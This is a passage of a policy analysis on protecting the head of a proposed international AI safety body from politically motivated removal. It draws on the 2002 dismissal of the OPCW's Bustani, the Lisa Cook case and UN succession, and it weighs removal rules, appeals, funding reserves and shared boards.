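Scher and colleagues defend the small Council by arguing that no agreement would work without the United States and China, where most of the leading AI development takes place, and that a small group can change the rules quickly. It is also reasonable for someone to be able to stop an official who has emergency powers over a whole industry. The draft relies less on its Director-General than the OPCW does on its own, because the two governments are expected to check on each other with their own intelligence services, and would continue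 to do so even if the Director-General gave in to one side. International inspections would be more vulnerable, since the Council must approve any challenge inspection and each government could apparently block one on its own territory.

| Body | Leader | Chosen by | Ban on instructions from governments | Removal | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | Director-General, four years, renewable once | Conference, on the Council's recommendation | Yes | No clause | Assessed contributions from all members |
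| UN scientific panel | Two Co-Chairs | The panel's 40 members | None in the resolution | No clause | Existing UN resources, voluntary contributions |
| International AI Safety Report | Chair, no set term in the rules | UK government | None in the 2024 rules | No clause | Not covered in the 2024 rules |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Director-General, four years, renewable once | Executive Council | None in Article III | Recall by the Council, no grounds listed | Assessed contributions from Council members |

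Other proposals are much less specific about leadership. In May 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI suggested in a short post that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, with the power to inspect systems and require audits. They did not discuss who would run it. The IAEA's Statute has no provision on dismissing the Director General, so an agency that copied the Statute would lack one too.

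Some researchers prefer a joint international project to build advanced AI, so that countries do not race each other. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored project as one possible condition for lifting the ban they propose, but do not describe how governments would choose or dismiss its head.

### The UN call of November 2026

At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework to manage the risks of AI. He asked governments to develop it within a year and back it with independent, credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested they could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)).

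The next day he told the Security Council that countries should use the scientific panel and the UN's annual meeting on AI governance to build this cooperation. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, where makers are held responsible for safety. In the remarks reported from the two meetings, he did not name an oversight agency or explain how its head would be independent of governments.

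The Barbados summit's own declaration focused instead on the AI capacity of developing countries, and urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in it. Mia Mottley, the Barbadian prime minister, said participants had also called for support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control.

American policy was already moving in another direction. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that in September President Trump had brought together AI executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation. The United States had also voted against the members of a purely advisory panel, so it is likely to resist a body with oversight powers. Guterres's second term ends on 31 December 2026, so the negotiations will fall to his successor, who will have about 11 months to meet Guterres's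 deadline.

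## How could the head of an international AI safety body be protected from removal?

An international AI safety body with real powers might have to declare a powerful member's AI system too unsafe to train further or release. No such body exists, so nobody knows what would happen to its head afterwards. The experience of other officials suggests that the most helpful protections would be a board that shares the decision and an appeal that keeps the head in office until judges have ruled. Neither would stop a government from leaving the body or withholding its funding.

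### Why the job would be harder than Bustani's

States that joined the OPCW had already promised to give up chemical weapons, so inspectors who reported against them were accusing them of keeping weapons they had renounced. By contrast, a government may be counting on an advanced AI system for economic growth or military strength, and halting the system could let a rival get ahead. That government would probably have more to gain from replacing the head of an AI safety body than the United States had from replacing the OPCW Director-General in 2002.

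The body would also depend on very few states. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty starts with only the United States and China. They could withhold their dues, as well as the chips, specialists and model access that evaluators need.

A tribunal may have to rule on the head's removal within weeks, because a government that wanted an AI system released might need the head out of office for only that long. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. The department lifted the ban before the end of the month. Bustani waited almost 15 months for the judgment on his removal.

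The American centre that tests AI models has no protection of this kind. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days of being hired, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Сизов cites Washington Post sources who said officials pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. By November the centre had only an acting head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

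None of this breaches Article 100, because the centre is a national agency. But it shows how quickly a testing body can lose its leader and its ability to speak publicly when no rule protects either.

### The 2002 vote under other rules

Bustani lost his post because the Conference did not count the 43 abstentions. The table shows how the same votes would have turned out under other rules. The figures come from the OPCW's report of the session and, for the Council, from the ILO Administrative Tribunal's judgment.

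| Rule for dismissal | Votes needed | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of yes and no votes (the actual rule) | 37 of 55 | 48 | Dismissed |
| Majority of states voting or abstaining | 50 of 98 | 48 | Stays |
| Two-thirds of states voting or abstaining | 66 of 98 | 48 | Stays |
| Majority of all members | 73 of 145 | 48 | Stays |
| Two-thirds of all members | 97 of 145 | 48 | Stays |
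| Prior recommendation from the Council | 28 of 41 | 17 | Stays |

Every alternative rule would have kept Bustani in office, although the mildest would have done so by only two votes. This assumes that governments would have voted the same way under a different rule, which is unlikely. The United States could let governments abstain in 2002, but if it had needed 73 votes, it would have had to win over 25 of the 43 abstainers or bring in states that had not attended. It might have found some of those votes, but governments that abstained to avoid offending either the United States or Brazil would have had to take a side in public.

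Requiring two-thirds of all members to vote for removal would make it too hard to remove the head. Only 98 states voted or abstained in 2002, and removal would have needed the votes of 97 of them, so two abstentions could have kept a Director-General in office, even one who had taken bribes. Requiring a majority of all members is demanding but workable, since the ICC's members reached that threshold when they removed Karim Khan.

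Requiring a majority of all members for removal protects the head less when the body has few members. In a body of 20 states, a government seeking removal would need only ten allies. In a body of two, each could veto removal, but a private agreement between them would be enough to remove the head. Weighting votes by computing power or budget share would similarly weaken the protection even in a large body, because the United States and China might together hold a majority.

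If the head could be dismissed only on the recommendation of a second, smaller body, a hostile government would have to win over both bodies. This rule would have saved Bustani in 2002. A government could get round it by winning over the smaller body first, perhaps by helping friendly states get elected to it. The rule could also protect a guilty head, because a minority of the smaller body could block a dismissal even if an inquiry had found misconduct.

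Requiring two bodies to agree on a successor can also leave the post empty. On 4 December 2026, the UN Security Council still had not agreed on a candidate to succeed António Guterres at the end of the month, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). The UN Charter has no provision for such a failure, as Massoud pointed out in October in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?* (2026). An AI treaty should name a deputy in advance to take over for a limited time. Otherwise, a government could silence the body by blocking every candidate.

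### A single term

A head who cannot serve a second term has no reason to please governments to win one. In December 2025, former UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon urged the Security Council to give the next Secretary-General one non-renewable seven-year term. He argued that the usual two five-year terms make the Secretary-General too dependent on the Council's permanent members (Massoud 2025, *Ban Ki-moon calls for single seven-year term for next UN chief*). The proposal dates from a 1996 study sponsored by the Dag Hammarskjöld and Ford Foundations (Deen 2025, *Is the UN Ready for a Non-Renewable 7-YearTerm for the Secretary-General?*).

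Governments have not adopted a single, non-renewable term for the UN Secretary-General. The next Secretary-General will serve five years with the possibility of five more, according to IISD's *Two More UN Secretary-General Candidates Face Member States* (2026). Devex's *The road to the 2026 UN secretary-general race begins now*, an opinion article by campaigners for a more open selection, reports only one outright refusal of a second term, but the threat of refusal can also influence incumbents who are never refused.

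Limiting the head to a single term would not have helped Bustani, who was already in his last term. The United States had him dismissed instead of waiting for that term to end. A longer single term would make waiting even less attractive to a government that wanted the head gone, so it should be combined with strong rules on dismissal.

It would also leave the head looking for work afterwards. A government or an AI company could hint at a well-paid job while a verdict was pending. The treaty could bar former heads from taking either kind of job for two years and guarantee them pay during that time.

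### Grounds for removal, and who decides whether they exist

A list of permitted grounds for removal forces governments to accuse the head of something specific, and "lack of confidence" would not have qualified in 2002. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, have similar protection. They serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause", which the law does not define. In August 2025 President Trump tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, over alleged false statements on mortgage applications from before she joined the bank. She denies wrongdoing.

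In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court judges let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues. They rejected the government's argument that courts could not review the president's view of what counts as cause. Whether there is cause depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. The main question for the judges was whether the charge shows that the official is unfit or merely serves to bring in a "more congenial" replacement. They did not decide whether the allegations against Cook were true or would justify dismissal.

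Even if a treaty lists the grounds for removal, a government can search an official's past until it finds something that fits one of them. The head of an AI body might well have worked for an AI company or owned shares in one, so opponents would have plenty to examine. The treaty could limit the grounds to conduct in office and dishonesty about interests that candidates had to declare. It should also allow removal for persistent failure to do the job or inability to do it because of illness, and rule out dismissal for a verdict reached in good faith.

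Governments could also change the list. On the day of the Cook ruling, the Supreme Court struck down similar protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission, abandoning a 91-year-old precedent (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*). The states in an AI body could amend their treaty after a verdict they disliked. A clause applying any amendment only to the next head would remove much of their incentive to do so.

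Somebody must also decide whether the charge is true before governments vote. The ICC's member states asked three judges for an opinion on Khan, and a committee of diplomats then overruled the judges. An AI body's rules could instead bar governments from voting unless a panel had found one of the listed grounds for removal proved.

Governments would then try to control the panel. This would be harder if an outsider, such as the president of the International Court of Justice, drew the panel's members by lot from a list that existed before the dispute. The panel should be able to question witnesses. It also needs a deadline, because the investigation and opinion in Khan's case took 16 months.

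A binding finding protects an official much more than a hearing does. Cook won her interim ruling because Trump had not given her proper notice and a chance to respond. But Chief Justice John Roberts noted that nothing prevented Trump from "trying again" after giving her both, and Trump suggested that he would. An accuser who only has to hear the defence can still dismiss the official afterwards, although Cook could then ask the courts to review the charge itself.

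### Keeping the head in office during an appeal

Federal Reserve Governor Cook kept her post because a court acted quickly. Trump notified her of her dismissal on 25 August 2025, and a district judge blocked it on 9 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Bustani had to leave at once because, under the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Statute*, challenging a decision does not suspend it. *ILO Tribunal*, a critical assessment by the staff union Union Syndicale, adds that the judges order no interim relief and have held no oral hearings since 1989.

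When the tribunal ruled in Bustani's favour, about 22 months of his term remained, but the Conference had already appointed Rogelio Pfirter to succeed him, 94 days after removing him. If the judges had ruled within three months, Bustani could have returned to a vacant post.

An AI treaty could delay any dismissal until the appeal is over. The head might have 14 days to appeal and the judges 60 days to decide. The delay should be automatic, because judges may not grant one if they have a choice. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Supreme Court kept two officials, Gwynne Wilcox and Cathy Harris, out of office while their cases ran. The court wanted to avoid the disruption of repeatedly removing and reinstating them.

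A government could try to evade the rule by suspending the head or demanding a period of leave, much as Latvia did with its central bank governor. The appeal should therefore cover suspensions. If a charge is so serious that the head cannot safely stay in office, the independent panel could order a short absence and hand the work to the deputy. Verdicts the head has already issued should remain in force.

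Reinstatement is a weaker form of the same protection, because it becomes awkward once a successor is in office. The treaty could make any successor temporary until the appeal ends. Even then, reinstatement could not undo what happened during the absence. For example, if an acting head allowed a company to release an AI system, the reinstated head could not recall every copy.

These appeals also depend on governments obeying judges. Cook and Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, Latvia's central bank governor, could turn to courts with real authority over the governments that had acted against them, but no international court has that authority over both the United States and China. A court order could still bind the organisation itself. Its staff control the offices, computer systems and publication of verdicts, so they could keep working for the lawful head even if a member state objected.

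### Money in advance

None of these rules stops a member from withholding money. Even under a stricter voting rule, the United States could still have threatened the OPCW's budget in 2002. Congress does not control the Federal Reserve's budget. An international body cannot copy that arrangement, but it could require members to pay in advance and hold the money in reserve.

The reserve needed depends on how many states share the cost. A reserve of one year's budget would last about four and a half years if a member that paid 22% of the budget stopped paying. If two members each paid half, it would last only two years after one of them stopped. Such a reserve need not be enormous, and for an international body as large as the British testing centre it would be roughly $80 million. ABC News reports that the centre's American counterpart receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British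 budget.

Governments could get around a financial reserve by refusing to refill it or by voting for a smaller budget. A rule that keeps the previous budget in force until members agree on a new one would deal with the second tactic. But secure funding would not give the body access to a model that a company or its government refuses to hand over for testing.

Companies, rather than governments, could fund the body. According to Сизов, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called in July 2026 for an independent standards body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokers. Company fees would make an AI body less dependent on governments, but its staff would then rely on the firms whose systems they judge. A fixed charge on all large developers, set years ahead, would be safer than fees that each company negotiates for its own tests.

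### Publishing verdicts and sharing the decision

If the head must publish each verdict before any vote on dismissal, governments cannot suppress it by replacing the head. Outsiders can also see what the head had just decided about the country seeking the dismissal. The treaty should set a deadline for publication, since officials who can choose when to publish can also stop publishing. Congress began asking in August 2026 why the American centre no longer released its reports. The public version could omit technical details that would help someone misuse the system.

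A government could respond by trying to remove the head before the verdict appears. Bustani lost his post before his inspectors had visited Iraq, so he had no finding to publish. The treaty could bar removal proceedings from the start of an evaluation until 30 days after the verdict is published. But a head facing removal could then open one evaluation after another to stay in office, so the panel would need the power to let a misconduct case go ahead during an evaluation.

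Governments would have less reason to remove the head if he or she shared decisions with a board of seven. If the board judged a system unsafe by five votes to two, a government would have to change two votes to reverse the verdict. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had some of this protection when it lost Robert Watson as chair.

One seat can still decide the outcome on a closely divided board. Sherman reports that replacing Cook could have given Trump's appointees a majority on the Federal Reserve's seven-member board. Staggered terms, which the Federal Reserve uses, slow a takeover because the seats do not all become vacant at once. The treaty would also have to fix the number of seats, or governments could add more.

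A board has drawbacks. It gives governments more people to press, and experts who owe their seats to rival blocs could deadlock, as Khrushchev's three heads would have at the UN. Majority voting would prevent a single bloc from stopping every decision, and members could stand aside from cases that involve their own country. To save time, the head alone could order a halt of up to 14 days, which would lapse unless the board confirmed it. The head would still choose which systems to test first, so governments would have some reason to remove the head.

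### A head who is incompetent, captured or wrong

These protections would also help keep a bad head in office. That is a more serious problem in AI than it was at the OPCW, because a laboratory can identify a nerve agent far more reliably than anyone can predict how a new AI system will behave. A head could set a country back years by wrongly stopping a system, or endanger many people by wrongly clearing it. A head working secretly for a company or a rival government might do either on purpose.

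Incompetence can be a listed ground for removal, provided the panel requires a persistent failure to do the job, not just unpopular decisions. Secret influence is harder to prove, but public declarations of interests would expose some of it, and a board limits the damage one person can do.

An honest mistake should not lead to removal, but governments need a way to correct it. They could ask for a second test by experts who had no part in the first, with a result due within a month. If the body published the evaluators' dissents, the second group could use them to decide what to check. A government that sincerely believed a verdict was wrong would then have a better option than attacking the person who issued it.

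Some bad heads would still stay in office because the panel could not prove the charge against them. Rimšēvičs, at Latvia's central bank, may have been one. A single term of five years instead of seven would shorten the time a bad head could stay, but it would also protect a good head somewhat less.

### Strong states could leave or never join

A government that cannot remove the head may abandon the body instead. The Supreme Court's history of American central banking gives the example of the Second Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1816. The president could appoint and remove only five of its 25 directors. President Andrew Jackson disliked a bank he could not control, and in 1832 he vetoed a bill to extend its charter. He then won re-election easily, and the bank did not survive. Congress waited almost 80 years, through a series of financial panics, before trying again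 to establish a central bank.

The United States could treat an AI body the same way. If the leading AI powers did not join, the body could publish opinions about their systems but would have little chance of inspecting them. Stronger protection for the head might therefore lead the most important states to refuse to sign the treaty.

The United States and China would need an independent head for their own purposes. Each would accept inspections mainly to be sure that the other was keeping to the same limits. If either could have the head dismissed after an unwelcome verdict, the other would get little in return for opening its own laboratories. Alexander Hamilton made a related argument about the First Bank of the United States in 1790, when he argued that people would not fully trust a bank under public direction because they would suspect political manipulation.

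This reply works for rivals that fear each other about equally, but it is much weaker for a state that believes it is far ahead and expects to stay there. A treaty can only make leaving slower, for example by keeping verdicts in force during a notice period. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, which is longer than some disputes over a single AI system would last. A notice period would not stop a government prepared to break the treaty openly.

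### Power without election

A small group of experts who could stop an AI system from being developed would affect jobs, medicine and national defence in countries where nobody had voted for them. Voters can punish a president who blocks a useful technology or releases a dangerous one, but they have no power over a foreign scientist with a fixed term. Six American judges thought political control important enough to strike down the Federal Trade Commission's protection from removal, and they would surely see less reason to accept similar independence for an international body.

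Governments could keep the main political choice by agreeing in advance how much risk is too much. The board would decide only whether a particular system exceeds that limit. Each verdict could lapse after six months unless a new test confirmed it. Members could also override a verdict by a large majority in a public vote, without removing the people who reached it. An override is preferable to a dismissal because governments take responsibility for the risk in their own names.

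This division of labour would not hold completely. Test results are often ambiguous, and experts who decide how much doubt to tolerate are making a political choice, whatever their mandate. Publishing their reasons lets others challenge that choice but does not give voters control over it. A body that can say no to a powerful government therefore involves some loss of democratic control.

### The combination most likely to last

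No AI body has tried any of these rules, so the following package is an inference from a small number of cases in other fields:

- a board of experts with staggered, non-renewable terms decides on each system and publishes its verdict by a fixed deadline
- the head serves a single term of five to seven years
- governments may vote on removal only after a standing panel has found a listed ground proved
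- removal then needs a majority of all members
- the dismissal takes effect only after a quick appeal
- the body holds at least one year's budget in reserve

Requiring two-thirds of all members to vote for removal would make even a justified removal too difficult. Requiring a recommendation from a council of governments would add another political veto, whereas the panel looks at the evidence. The treaty should also provide for reinstatement, in case a government forces the head out before the appeal is over.

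If negotiators accepted only two of these protections, the board and the delayed dismissal would be best. Both take effect within the few weeks that matter, while compensation comes years later and a single term helps only against governments willing to wait.

The package would have blocked the campaign against Bustani at several points in 2002. A panel would have had to find that the American complaints included a listed ground for removal, and Douglas Scott had found none. The motion to remove him would then have fallen 25 votes short. A reserve equal to one year's budget would easily have covered the €6 million under threat. The United States could still have left the OPCW, but it would have lost its vote and its right to request inspections in other countries.

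The package would protect the head much less if the United States and China both wanted them removed. The two countries could deny the evaluators access to most of the systems worth testing, impose sanctions on the board's members, or leave together and create a new body by treaty, with a more obedient head.
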